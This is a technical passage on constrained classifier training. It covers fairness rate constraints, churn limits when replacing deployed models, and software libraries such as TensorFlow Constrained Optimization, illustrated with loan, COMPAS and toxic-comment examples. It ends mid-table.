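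Group A in the loan example has a base rate of 0.5 and a precision and recall of 0.8, so its false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Suppose the lender improves its model until group B also has a precision and recall of 0.8. Group B's base rate is 0.25, so its false positive rate is 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.067. The lender approves 80 of the 100 repayers in group B and 20 of the 300 non-repayers. A non-repayer in group A is now three times as likely to get a loan as one in group B. Raising group B's false positive rate to 0.20 would require 40 more loans to non-repayers and lower its precision to 80/140, or 0.57.

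A classifier cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds when base rates differ between groups, except in special cases such as when it makes no false positives. It can still satisfy both approximately if the limits are loose enough, as Jiang and Dobriban's post-processing method does with some loss of accuracy.

Chouldechova checked the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. COMPAS had approximately equal precision for the two groups at high-risk cutoffs of 4 and above, but its error rates differed across the whole range of cutoffs. With these base rates, if precision and recall were equal for both groups, a Black defendant who would not reoffend would be about 1.6 times as likely as a White one to be labeled high-risk. The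 recorded difference was larger because recall was also higher for Black defendants.

The difference in false positive rates matters because courts act on the label. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the expected gap in sentence length between the two groups is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the range of sentences. With rates of 0.20 and 0.067 and a range of two years, the gap is 3.2 months.

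### Three players for constraints that stay nonlinear

Predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups, remains nonlinear after multiplying out the denominators, because this leaves products of the two groups' rates, such as group A's correct approvals times group B's total approvals. Jiang and Dobriban avoid these products by fixing a common precision level in advance. For example, keeping each of two groups' precision between 0.70 and 0.75 takes four linear constraints. However, a badly chosen level reduces accuracy.

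Narasimhan and colleagues handle nonlinear constraints directly by adding slack variables. These change during training, unlike the slack in a parity constraint, which the developer fixes beforehand. Each variable replaces a rate in the nonlinear function and sets an upper limit on that rate, so the constraints on the classifier itself are ordinary caps on its rates.

Suppose a lender combines group B's false positive rate and miss rate by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and requires the result to be at most 0.3. The current rates of 0.20 and 0.40 give about 0.45. Slack variables of 0.18 and 0.24 meet the limit exactly, so the classifier must keep its false positive rate at or below 0.18 and its miss rate at or below 0.24. If the miss rate proves harder to reduce, its multiplier grows, and the slack variables might move to 0.084 and 0.288, which still meet the limit but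 allow more misses and fewer bad loans.

This adds a third player to Cotter and colleagues' game. The slack player chooses the slack variables that are best for the current multipliers, and needs no surrogate because the function is smooth in these variables even though the rates change in jumps. The model player still trains on surrogates and the multiplier player still responds to the true rates, but the multipliers now also apply to the nonlinear limit on the slack variables.

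Using surrogates only for the model player matters more here than with linear constraints, because some nonlinear functions are defined only for certain inputs. For example, the logarithm of a rate is undefined at zero or below, and a surrogate that underestimates a rate can be negative.

The convergence proof of Narasimhan and colleagues covers functions that are convex in the rates. After T rounds, the constraint violation shrinks in proportion to 1/T^ω and the excess error in proportion to 1/T^(1/2-ω), where the developer chooses ω between 0 and 1/2. Setting ω = 1/4 gives the fourth-root rate, at which halving both quantities takes 16 times as many rounds. As in Cotter and colleagues' theorem, the excess error is relative to the best classifier that satisfies the surrogate constraints. With an optimisation oracle and constraints that some classifier can satisfy with a margin, both quantities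 shrink in proportion to 1/T^(1/2), apart from the oracle's own error.

Their first experiment minimizes a convex function, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each group's share of positive predictions and the overall share of positive labels. The error rate could be at most 1.1 times that of an unconstrained classifier. Across six datasets, the three-player mixture's test error was 1.03 to 1.12 times the unconstrained error. Group thresholds set for zero disparity almost eliminated the divergence, but on a dataset of law students they raised the error to 1.45 times the unconstrained error. On Communities and Crime, the three-player method reduced the divergence from 0.224 to 0.094, while two earlier constrained training methods left it at 0.158 and 0.166. The earlier methods did slightly better on the law school data.

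A difference between two precisions is not convex, and there Narasimhan and colleagues offer heuristics without a proof. They first rewrite the difference as a sum of ratios with positive signs. For a gap of at most 0.05 in group A's favour, the constraint is

TP_A/(TP_A + FP_A) + FP_B/(TP_B + FP_B) ≤ 1.05

The subscripts mark the group, and the second ratio is the share of group B's loans that go bad. The loan example gives 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.30, which exceeds the limit by 0.25. (A table in the paper prints FN in place of FP in the definition of predictive parity, which would make it a gap in recall, but the text has the right formula.)

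One heuristic gives every numerator and every denominator its own slack variable and takes gradient steps on all of them. The ratio of two slack variables isn't convex, so the game may have no equilibrium to settle into. The other heuristic uses the fact that a ratio a/b equals the smallest value of

u²·b - 2u·√(b - a) + 1

over all choices of u. In group B, approvals make up 0.30 of applicants and correct approvals 0.15. The best u is about 1.29, and the expression comes to 0.5 - 1 + 1 = 0.5, which is the precision. For a fixed u, the expression is convex in the quantities that replace a and b - a, so the algorithm can update u and the other variables in turn. Both heuristics assume that no denominator falls below some positive minimum, which rules out a classifier that makes no positive predictions for one group. Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019), in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics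 with Three Players*, the conference version of the work, present only the heuristic with a slack variable for each numerator and denominator.

The preprint tests parity in the F-measure, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), rather than predictive parity. The F-measure combines precision and recall and leads to the same kind of constraint. The objective was to maximize the overall F-measure, and the protected group's F-measure could be at most 0.01 below everyone else's. All the models were linear. In the table, the first figure is the overall F-measure on test data and the second is the constraint violation.

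| Dataset | No constraint, threshold tuned for F-measure | Separate slack variables | Formula with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.671, 0.11 | 0.618, 0.04 | 0.629, 0.06 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.761, 0.07 | 0.735, 0.06 | 0.692, 0.12 |
| Law school | 0.975, 0.09 | 0.927, 0.04 | 0.911, 0.01 |
| Adult | 0.687, 0.05 | 0.655, 0.04 | 0.592, 0.02 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.969, 0.17 | 0.838, 0.05 | 0.829, 0.02 |
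| Business Entity | 0.783, 0.03 | 0.764, -0.04 | 0.762, -0.04 |

These figures are for the shrunken mixtures. Both heuristics reduced the violation on five of the six datasets, and on Business Entity they removed it while lowering the overall F-measure by 2 points. On the crime data, the formula with u increased the violation from 0.07 to 0.12 and lowered the F-measure. The test set contains only about 500 of that dataset's 1,495 communities, so sampling error may explain part of the result. The drop in overall F-measure varied widely on the other datasets. It was 13 to 14 points on the Wikipedia comments, and on Adult the formula with u lowered the F-measure by almost 10 points while reducing the violation by 3.

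## Replacing a deployed classifier without losing what it got right

Fairness gaps and precision floors describe a single classifier. Most classifiers companies deploy replace an earlier one, and a new model with better average accuracy can still fail on cases the old model handled correctly. A developer can limit such failures by partitioning the data according to the old model's decisions and putting rate constraints on the partitions.

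### Splitting the data by the old model's decisions

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples has a new model that raises accuracy from 78% to 83% and reverses 120 of the old model's 1,000 decisions. A reversal is a win if it corrects a mistake and a loss if it introduces one.

| Partition | Reversed in group A | Reversed in group B | Total | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: repayers the old model approved | 3 of 240 | 12 of 60 | 15 of 300 | loss |
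| Q: repayers the old model rejected | 36 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 40 of 100 | win |
| R: non-repayers the old model approved | 40 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 45 of 120 | win |
| S: non-repayers the old model rejected | 5 of 240 | 15 of 240 | 20 of 480 | loss |

Churn, the share of decisions that change, is 12%. Cotter and colleagues also define loss-only churn, which counts only the losses, and the win-loss ratio, which here is 85/35, or 2.4. Two further goals compare whole groups. "No lost benefits" requires the new model to label each group positive at least as often as the old one did. "Not worse off" requires it to be at least as accurate for each group. All five are rate constraints:

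| Goal | Rate constraint | New model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn at most 10% | 0.42·p-(P and R) + 0.58·p+(Q and S) ≤ 0.10 | 0.12 | missed by 0.02 |
| Loss-only churn at most 5% | 0.385·p-(P) + 0.615·p+(S) ≤ 0.05 | 0.045 | met |
| Win-loss ratio at least 2 | 600·p-(P) + 100·p-(Q) + 120·p+(R) + 960·p+(S) ≤ 220 | 205 | met |
| No lost benefits | p-(A) ≤ 0.50, and p-(B) ≤ 0.70 | 0.503 and 0.695 | missed in A, met in B |
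| Not worse off | 0.5·p-(A1) + 0.5·p+(A0) ≤ 0.20, and 0.25·p-(B1) + 0.75·p+(B0) ≤ 0.25 | 0.087 and 0.295 | met in A, missed in B |

This model meets one of the two group goals and fails the other. Group A gets two fewer loans than before, but 273 of its repayers are approved, up from 240. Group B gets two more loans, but 52 of its repayers are approved, down from 60, and ten more of its loans go to people who won't repay. Overall accuracy rises five points, entirely because of group A, but accuracy in group B falls from 75% to 70.5%.

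The old model meets all five constraints because it changes none of its own decisions. So if the new type of model can reproduce those decisions, the constraints always have a solution, unlike the precision floor and parity ratio that conflicted in the loan example.

Unlike churn, loss-only churn requires labels to measure, and its definition varies. The preprint by Cotter and colleagues divides the losses by the number of correct old decisions in one place and by the size of the whole dataset in another. For the lender, these give 4.5% and 3.5%, so a 4% cap would reject the new model under the first definition and accept it under the second.

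### What churn costs in testing

A company that repeatedly updates a model must decide each time whether the new version is better. Because a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, Goh and colleagues recommend drawing a fresh sample for each comparison and labelling only the cases on which the two models disagree, so the cost of labelling depends on the churn.

Goh and colleagues compare a deployed model that is 70% accurate with a candidate that is 75% accurate. In the best case, the models disagree on 5% of cases and the candidate is right on all of them. About a dozen labels are then enough to show that the candidate is better, since two equally good models would produce twelve wins in a row about once in 4,096 tries. In the worst case, the candidate corrects 30% of cases and breaks 25%, so the models disagree on 55%. Goh and colleagues estimate that closer to 1,000 labels are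 then needed.

The number is larger because only 30 of every 55 disagreements are wins, and that rate, 54.5%, is hard to distinguish from an even split. A standard calculation gives about 950 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence.

For a yes-or-no classifier, churn is the share of wins plus the share of losses, and the gain in accuracy is the share of wins minus the share of losses. The share of losses is half the difference between churn and gain, which in the loan example is (0.12 - 0.05)/2 = 0.035. A churn cap also limits the possible gain, since a model that changes 3% of decisions can't gain more than three points. Cotter and colleagues therefore suggest loss-only churn, which leaves the model free to correct mistakes.

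High churn can confuse users and destabilise other systems that depend on the classifier. A developer can set different caps on churn for different places, for example a tighter one in Norway than in Vietnam if checking decisions costs more in Norway.

### An interface element at Google

Goh and colleagues tested a churn cap on a Google classifier that predicts whether to show a user a particular element of an interface. They wanted a more accurate model with recall no lower than the deployed model's, and with few changed decisions. They used three datasets and kept 20% of each for testing:

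| Dataset | Examples | Labels | Sampling | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 131,840 | by hand | active, favouring informative examples | minimise errors |
| D2 | 53,877 | by hand | random | minimise false positives, with a floor on recall |
| D3 | 68,892 | none | random | cap churn |

Active sampling makes D1 useful for learning but unsuitable for measuring rates, because its examples don't represent the cases the classifier handles in use. Goh and colleagues therefore measured recall and churn on the random samples. They compared their method, the convex rounds described earlier, with a support vector machine trained without constraints and then thresholded to reach the required recall.

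With thresholded decisions, their classifier had lower churn and a lower error rate than the baseline at every churn target, and it met the recall floor. They chose the strength of the weight penalty to suit the baseline, so the comparison did not favour their classifier. The error may be lower because the old model's decisions on D3 act as additional labels, but the experiment did not test this.

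With randomised decisions, churn matched the target closely on the training data but less closely on the test data. Goh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the model had about 30,000 parameters and only about 55,000 unlabelled training examples. Thresholding reduced churn well below the target, except at the lowest target. The results are averages over ten runs and appear only as plots. They show that the cap worked, but not how it compares with other ways of reducing churn, because the baseline was not designed to reduce it.

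### Regional limits in Map Intent and Filtering

Two of Cotter and colleagues' Google tasks set limits relative to an existing model in each of ten regions. In Map Intent, the classifier decides whether a search query calls for a map, as "coffee near me" does but "coffee health benefits" does not. The "not worse off" constraint requires accuracy in every region to be at least that of the production model.

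The Filtering classifier decides whether to discard a search result as irrelevant before a user sees it. The production model predicted a numerical score, and Google thresholded it at zero to get a decision. Cotter and colleagues trained the new model directly on yes-or-no labels, with the constraint that it lose at most 5% of the old model's correct decisions in each region.

The table gives results on the test data for the hinge method and the two versions of the proxy-Lagrangian method, including the violation in the worst region.

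| Method | Map Intent, error | Map Intent, violation | Filtering, error | Filtering, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.3104 | 0.0319 | 0.2761 | 0.3227 |
| Hinge, shrunken mixture | 0.3124 | 0.0313 | 0.3369 | -0.0012 |
| Swap regret, shrunken mixture | 0.2997 | 0.0176 | 0.3239 | 0.0130 |
| External regret, shrunken mixture | 0.3101 | 0.0231 | 0.3243 | 0.0065 |

On Map Intent, the swap-regret mixture made about 1,300 fewer errors than the unconstrained model on 120,000 test queries and came closer to the regional limits. Its training error was also lower, 0.2949 against 0.3093. Constraints can't lower the minimum possible training error, so the unconstrained run must have stopped short of that minimum. The mixture's lower error is therefore partly due to imperfect optimisation, and developers shouldn't expect constraints to improve accuracy in general. In at least one region,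 the mixture was still 1.8 points less accurate than the production model.

On Filtering, improving accuracy conflicted with preserving the production model's correct decisions. Unconstrained training reduced the error rate from 39.72% to 27.61%, but in the worst region, the new model lost about 37% of the decisions that the old model had got right. The swap-regret mixture reduced the worst loss to 6.3%, just above the limit. Its error rate was 32.39%, which kept about 60% of the improvement in accuracy.

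Regional limits can be read as fairness constraints, since they stop a developer from improving the average at the expense of one region. Cotter and colleagues illustrate "not worse off" with a new driving test that is better than the written one at judging whether people who can't read are safe drivers. The constraint would require the new test to be at least as accurate as the written one for other groups, such as teenagers and older people.

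The constraints in the two Google tasks protect people differently. An accuracy floor lets a region lose many correct decisions if it gains at least as many on other examples, whereas a limit on loss-only churn caps the number lost, regardless of gains. The difference matters to a user who depended on a particular answer, because a new correct answer for someone else doesn't make up for losing it.

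### Training on the old model's scores

Adding a churn constraint makes training more complicated. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, showed that a simpler procedure has the same solution. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a mixture of the true labels and another model's scores, and here the other model is the old one. Their algorithm works as follows:

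1. Choose several mixing weights λ between 0 and 1.
2. For each λ, replace every label with λ × label + (1 - λ) × old score, and train a model on the result.
3. Keep the most accurate model that meets the churn cap.

Suppose the old model predicted a 0.7 probability that an applicant would repay, and the applicant did not repay. With λ = 0.6, the training target is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

The proof shows that the best classifier under a churn constraint is also such a mixture, with the true probabilities in place of the labels. If that applicant's true chance of repaying is 0.4, the best score at λ = 0.6 is 0.52, and the lender still approves the loan. At λ = 0.8 the score falls to 0.46, and the lender rejects the loan. A looser churn cap means a larger λ, so the new model differs more from the old one.

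The equivalence applies when churn is defined as the average divergence between the two models' probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, a move from 0.51 to 0.49 hardly changes that average but reverses the decision, so a developer still has to count the changed decisions. Each value of λ also needs its own training run, as with the penalty weights discussed earlier.

### Limits on lost answers in 2025 and 2026

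Recent work usually calls an example that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that have to learn new categories. When they retrained a network on the image collection CIFAR-100 without any precautions, 14.0% of the test images from the old categories became negative flips. Their method, which makes the network favour the old categories and distils from both the old model and a separately trained new one, reduced this to 9.3%, with a slightly lower overall error. On the larger ImageNet collection, negative flips fell from 9.2% to 6.1%. The developer controls the balance with a tuning parameter, not an explicit limit on negative flips.

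Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, teaches a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images to choose "none of the above" when a question has no valid answer. Zhang maximises the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, while limiting lost correct answers to 0 or 0.5% of the answerable questions. This is a Neyman-Pearson rate constraint, with abstention as the positive prediction.

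A small classifier scores how answerable each question looks, and the program replaces the model's answer with "none of the above" if the score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold can only increase both correct abstentions and losses, so Zhang picks the highest threshold that stays within the budget on held-out data. The evaluation used 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones:

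| Version | Correct abstentions | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 54.6% | none |
| Budget of 0 | 61.9% | 0 |
| Budget of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 |
| Same scores, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 |

The table shows that the limit rules out most of the possible gain in abstention. Zhang applies the limit to losses instead of average accuracy because the average can hide them. A rival method lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by only 0.37 percentage points, but it lost 62 answers and corrected 41 others. *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. Adding new categories changed decisions about old labels on 60 to 67% of images, although the share of sets containing the true label changed little.

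New versions of language models also fail some problems that the old versions solved. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In five updates within a model family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296 problems, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of these.

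Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of requests with the highest estimated risk back to the old model. This repairs some losses but gives up some wins. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three problems on a 164-problem test.

### When the old model was unfair

The main objection to all these constraints is that the old model may be a bad reference point. A churn constraint treats the old decisions as correct labels. If the old model rejected too many people in group B, each rejection the new model corrects uses up part of the churn allowance. "No lost benefits" would keep group B's approval rate from falling below 30%, but would not require the lender to raise it.

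In *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025), Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues require the new model to meet a minimum level of fairness and limit how many predictions can differ from the old model's. They prove that, for a given number of changes, the ratio of the two groups' positive prediction rates improves most when the changes either only add positive predictions in the disadvantaged group or only remove them in the other.

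In the loan example, the approval ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. Under a churn cap of 3%, the lender can change 30 decisions. Approving 30 more people in group B raises the ratio to 0.75, and rejecting 30 more in group A raises it to only 0.67. A ratio of 0.8 needs at least 40 changes, so no model can reach it under this cap.

A limit on loss-only churn would still allow the ratio to reach 0.8 here, because approving all 40 of group B's rejected repayers would achieve this without any losses. But a real lender may be unable to count these approvals as wins, because its data seldom includes outcomes for rejected applicants.

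Di Gennaro and colleagues argue for limiting changes because experts may have spent a lot of time validating the old model. Their method multiplies the old model's score by a learned factor, and the decision changes only when the factor is negative. A penalty keeps the factor close to 1. In one example on COMPAS, the ratio of positive rates between racial groups rose from 0.60 to 0.78 with 8% of decisions changed, and accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. On COMPAS and a law school dataset, the method generally needed fewer changes than the methods it was compared with at similar levels of accuracy and fairness. Penalty weights control the number of changes only indirectly, so a developer who has promised to change at most 8% of decisions has to find the weights by trial.

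An audit after the replacement has to compare both models on the same new labelled cases. Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated such audits in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. Switching from one common method of computing 95% confidence intervals to another reduced the share of intervals that contained the true change in disparity from 92.2% to 84.6%. They recommend fixing an explicit decision margin and reporting each group's performance separately. The separate figures are necessary because a gap can also close when performance gets worse for the better-off group.

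## Toxic comment detection and the software for rate constraints

In February 2020 Google announced TensorFlow Constrained Optimization, a free library that lets developers write rate constraints in a few lines of code. Zaldivar's announcement illustrated it with a classifier that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Without constraints, the classifier treated words about sexuality as a strong sign of abuse, so it often flagged harmless comments that contained them.

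### The comments and the topic groups

The data come from the Conversation AI project, which asked crowd workers to label over 100,000 comments from English Wikipedia. A toxic comment is "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable". The full worked example, notebook.community's *Wiki Talk Comments Toxicity Prediction*, trains on 95,692 comments, 9.7% of which are toxic.

The program assigns comments to four topic groups by searching for listed terms, such as "lesbian" for sexuality or "muslim" for religion. A comment can belong to several groups or to none. The last two columns are calculated from the shares.

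| Topic group | Share of comments | Toxic share | Harmless comments in training, about | False alarms a 2% cap allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 1.30% | 37.0% | 780 | 15 |
| Gender identity | 5.34% | 7.7% | 4,720 | 94 |
| Religion | 1.87% | 8.6% | 1,640 | 32 |
| Race | 4.82% | 9.2% | 4,190 | 83 |

The search that forms the groups looks for strings of letters instead of whole words, so the groups include unrelated comments. The gender identity list, for example, includes "trans" and "cis", which also occur in "translate" and "decision". This probably explains why gender identity is the largest group and why its toxic share is close to the average. A cap on this group's false positive rate therefore mostly protects comments that have nothing to do with gender.

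### Writing the constraint in code

Let Dk0 be the harmless comments in topic group k. A positive prediction flags a comment as toxic, so the constraint for each of the four groups is

p+(Dk0) ≤ 0.02

and training minimises the overall error rate. The model is a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. It reads up to 250 words of a comment, converts each word into 100 numbers that another system learned earlier, and outputs a single score.

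Training in batches of 128 comments makes the false positive rates of small groups hard to measure. An average batch contains fewer than two comments from the sexuality group, and only about one of these is harmless, so the group's measured false positive rate is usually 0 or 1. The notebook therefore uses two streams of batches. It measures the error rate on batches from the whole training set, and the false positive rates on batches containing only comments from the four groups. A batch from the second stream has on average at least 12 comments about sexuality, about eight of them harmless. This doesn't bias the constraint, because the second stream includes every comment from each group. The measurement is still noisy, since one false positive among eight harmless comments gives a rate of 12.5%.

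TensorFlow publishes an official version of the tutorial. Its text describes a cap for every group, but its code caps only the sexuality group. In simplified form, the code does this:

```
all_ctx   = rate_context(scores, labels)      # whole training set
group_ctx = rate_context(scores, labels)      # four topic groups only
sex_ctx   = group_ctx.subset(mentions_sexuality)

problem = minimise  error_rate(all_ctx)
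          such that false_positive_rate(sex_ctx) <= 0.02

optimiser = ProxyLagrangianOptimizer(Adam, constraints = 1)

repeat for each pair of batches:
    load the next batch from each stream
    optimiser.minimise(problem, network weights + multipliers)
```

A rate context holds the scores and labels of the examples in the current batch. The `subset` function restricts it to one partition, and `false_positive_rate` restricts it further to the harmless comments. The developer can add, subtract and scale rates with ordinary arithmetic, then use a comparison sign to turn the result into a constraint. For example, a demographic parity limit would be `positive_prediction_rate(A) - positive_prediction_rate(B) <= 0.05`. The library converts the subtraction into the standard form.

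Each call to `minimise` updates both the network and the multipliers by the proxy-Lagrangian method of Cotter and colleagues, with a hinge as the default surrogate. The library's documentation, available on Ecosyste.ms' *TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO)*, includes a small test of this setup, in which a linear classifier must reach a recall of 0.9 on 1,000 simulated points, 200 of them with the wrong label. The constraint raised recall from 0.802 to 0.8998 and the average hinge loss from 0.613 to 0.684.

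The library also has functions that shrink a mixture of models, measure constraints on a separate dataset, and handle ratios such as precision by adding slack variables.

### Results on the comments

The unconstrained network had a false positive rate below 2% over all test comments, but a much higher rate on comments about sexuality. The constrained network produced far fewer false positives on those comments, and its overall accuracy was slightly lower. Zaldivar reports significantly lower false positive rates in all four groups. The published results show the group rates as bar charts, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to state.

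According to the training log, the program saved the constrained network 11 times during training and tested each version on validation data. The last version misclassified 4.7% of the comments, and its highest false positive rate in any group was 1.9%. A classifier that never flagged anything would misclassify about 9.7%. The program then chose one of the saved versions with a heuristic like the one Cotter and colleagues used to choose among networks.

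The comparison uses one training run for each network, and the runs differ in more than the constraint. The unconstrained network made two passes through the data with a standard classification loss. The constrained network made one pass with a hinge loss, and the program selected it from several versions. These choices could explain some of the difference in accuracy.

The caps also put no limit on missed toxic comments, and both networks missed many. notebook.community's version of the tutorial warns that adding a limit on misses for every group would probably leave only trivial solutions, such as giving every comment the same label. Instead, it trains a third network to minimise

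½ × (highest false positive rate) + ½ × (highest miss rate)

where each maximum covers the whole dataset and the four groups. The library turns each maximum into a slack variable and requires every rate in the list to stay below it, which makes ten constraints. At the last saved version, the objective was 0.199 on validation data. A worst false positive rate of 10% with a worst miss rate of 30% would give about the same value. The third network missed fewer toxic comments than the other two, but it had more false alarms and lower accuracy.

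### Errors within a topic group

The notebook's developers caution that with constrained training, "you at best get what you ask for!" They split the test set's sexuality group by term. Of the comments containing "gay", 55.9% were toxic, compared with 7.6% of those containing "straight". The third network had a higher false positive rate on comments containing "gay" or "bisexual" than on the whole group.

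A 2% cap on the sexuality group's false positive rate would allow the same problem. Roughly 30% of the group's harmless comments contain "gay." If all the false positives were among these comments, their false positive rate could exceed 6% while the group stayed within its cap.

The network missed every toxic comment containing "heterosexual", but this finding may be based on a single comment. Only 0.03% of test comments contain the word, and 11.1% of these are toxic, which could mean one in nine. The developers advise against constraining such tiny groups directly, because the result would generalise poorly, and recommend collecting more data first.

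### What developers use now

The last change to the code of Google's library was on 9 July 2021, according to data gathered in autumn 2025 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The owners had not archived the repository, which had 13 open issues. The latest release of the installable package is older. Ecosyste.ms' spring 2025 listing, *tensorflow-constrained-optimization*, dates it to about five years earlier and records 454 downloads in a month.

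The closest replacement is Cooper, which works with PyTorch, the framework most machine learning researchers now use. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, describe Google's library as unmaintained and say its design heavily influenced theirs. Cooper accepts any equality or inequality constraint that the developer can compute from a model. It offers the ordinary Lagrangian, a quadratic penalty and the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation to the ordinary Lagrangian. It also includes the proxy-Lagrangian technique for constraints on counts, and several multiplier update rules meant to reduce oscillation. For the Wikipedia problem, a developer would write the code that counts false positives in each group, and Cooper would adjust the multipliers.

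Microsoft's Fairlearn mainly offers the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues and the group thresholds of Hardt, Price and Srebro, according to *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024). Users can choose among five fairness definitions, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. Its documentation does not support text or image classifiers. Delaney and colleagues developed OxonFair, a rival toolkit, so their comparisons deserve some caution.

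OxonFair uses validation data to set a threshold for each group. The developer chooses an objective, a constraint and a limit, for example the highest accuracy with a recall of at least 0.9 in every group. The constraint can be any measure based on the four counts in the confusion matrix. The program sorts each group's examples by score and keeps running totals of positives and negatives, so it can look up the counts for any threshold without rereading the data. It then tries combinations of thresholds across the groups.

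The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. With two groups on the Adult data, the search took 0.04 seconds after 0.6 seconds of model training, while Fairlearn's reductions method took 20 seconds. With five groups, the search took 43.5 seconds and the reductions method took 47 seconds.

| | Google's library | Cooper | Fairlearn | OxonFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | sums and ratios of rates | anything the developer can compute | five fairness definitions | any measure based on confusion counts |
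| Main algorithms | Lagrangian and proxy-Lagrangian | Lagrangian, augmented Lagrangian, quadratic penalty, proxy-Lagrangian | reductions and group thresholds | search over group thresholds |
| Models | TensorFlow | PyTorch | tables of data | tables, text and images |

Validation data matter most when a model memorises its training set. Delaney and colleagues trained decision trees on Adult with default settings, and the trees classified every training example correctly. Training recall was therefore 1 in every group, so Fairlearn's reductions method had no gap to correct. On the test set, the recall gap was 8.8 points. OxonFair reduced it to 1.1 points at the same accuracy of 81%.

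OxonFair can also estimate a person's group when the true one is unknown. Delaney and colleagues tested this on language models that detect hate speech and toxic comments. They limited the gap in recall between groups to 5 points on validation data, and tuned the thresholds separately for accuracy, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples) and the F-measure. For three religious groups in a set of toxic comments, the test gap fell from 7.3 points to between 2.4 and 4.8. For men and women in a set of tweets, it fell from 21.4 points to between 2.1 and 8.5, and two of the three versions exceeded the limit. Using the true groups did not reliably improve the results. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the shortage of positive examples.

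### How reliably the algorithms meet their constraints

The benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues compares constrained-training algorithms on neural networks, but it constrains gaps in the training loss between groups, not gaps in rates. In one experiment, a small network predicts whether people in Oklahoma earn over $50,000, using data on 17,917 people. The average losses for white and non-white people may differ by at most 0.005. The researchers compared four algorithms with unconstrained training and with training that uses a fairness penalty.

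Two of the algorithms are augmented Lagrangian methods, one of which adds a smoothing term that keeps the parameters close to a running average of their past values. The third, a switching method, lowers the loss when the constraint is met and the violation when it isn't. The fourth, Stochastic Ghost, finds each step by solving a small optimisation problem on random batches.

The table's first two columns are averages over five short tuning runs on validation data, and the last two are averages over ten runs on test data. The gap in positive rates is calculated by doubling the benchmark's fairness score, which for two groups is half the gap.

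| Method | Loss | Violation of the loss limit | Test error | Gap in positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.406 | 0.020 | 20.9% | 19.6 points |
| Fairness penalty | 0.539 | 0.004 | 21.1% | 18.2 points |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.445 | 0.007 | 24.4% | 11.6 points |
| Augmented Lagrangian, smoothed | 0.447 | 0.007 | 22.3% | 16.6 points |
| Switching | 0.567 | 0.003 | 21.2% | 20.6 points |
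| Stochastic Ghost | 0.475 | 0.015 | 23.9% | 17.2 points |

None of the chosen settings met the limit consistently. The switching method could bring the violation to zero, but only with a loss of at least 0.626, barely better than an untrained network's 0.7. Although it had the smallest violation in the table, it had the largest gap in positive rates. A limit on the loss gap is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on the rates, as is the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues.

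A companion experiment in *humancompatible.train* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) constrained positive rates directly. It used data on 46,144 people in Virginia and required the positive rate of each of five marital-status groups to stay within 0.05 of the overall rate. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian and the switching method each ran five times for one minute. Both kept the constraint values within bounds, and the augmented Lagrangian lowered the loss faster. The program measured the rates with a differentiable substitute for the counts, so the experiment doesn't show how many positive and negative decisions the final networks made.

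Augmented Lagrangians may also remove the need for a random mixture of models. *AL-CoLe* (2025) compares the plain and augmented versions on a fairness task, using the same settings for both. The augmented version's multipliers oscillated less, and its final model was slightly more accurate and closer to the constraints than the plain version's. A random mixture of the plain version's models did about as well as the augmented version's final model.

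The most direct recent test of Google's library does not involve fairness. Peng, Travadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification*, required a precision or a recall of at least 0.9 on four datasets with few positive examples. They compared the library with their own method, which avoids surrogates for the counts. It gives each example an extra variable s between 0 and 1 to represent the decision. If a is the example's score and t the threshold, the method requires

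s + max(0, s + a - 1 - t) - max(0, s + a - t) = 0

For a score of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, the left-hand side of the equation is 1 + 0.2 - 1.2 = 0 when s = 1 and -0.2 when s = 0.5. Only the correct decision satisfies the equation, unless the score equals the threshold. The left-hand side still has useful slopes. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Floor of 0.9 on | Library, training | Library, test | Exact method, training | Exact method, test |
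|---|---|---|---|---|---|
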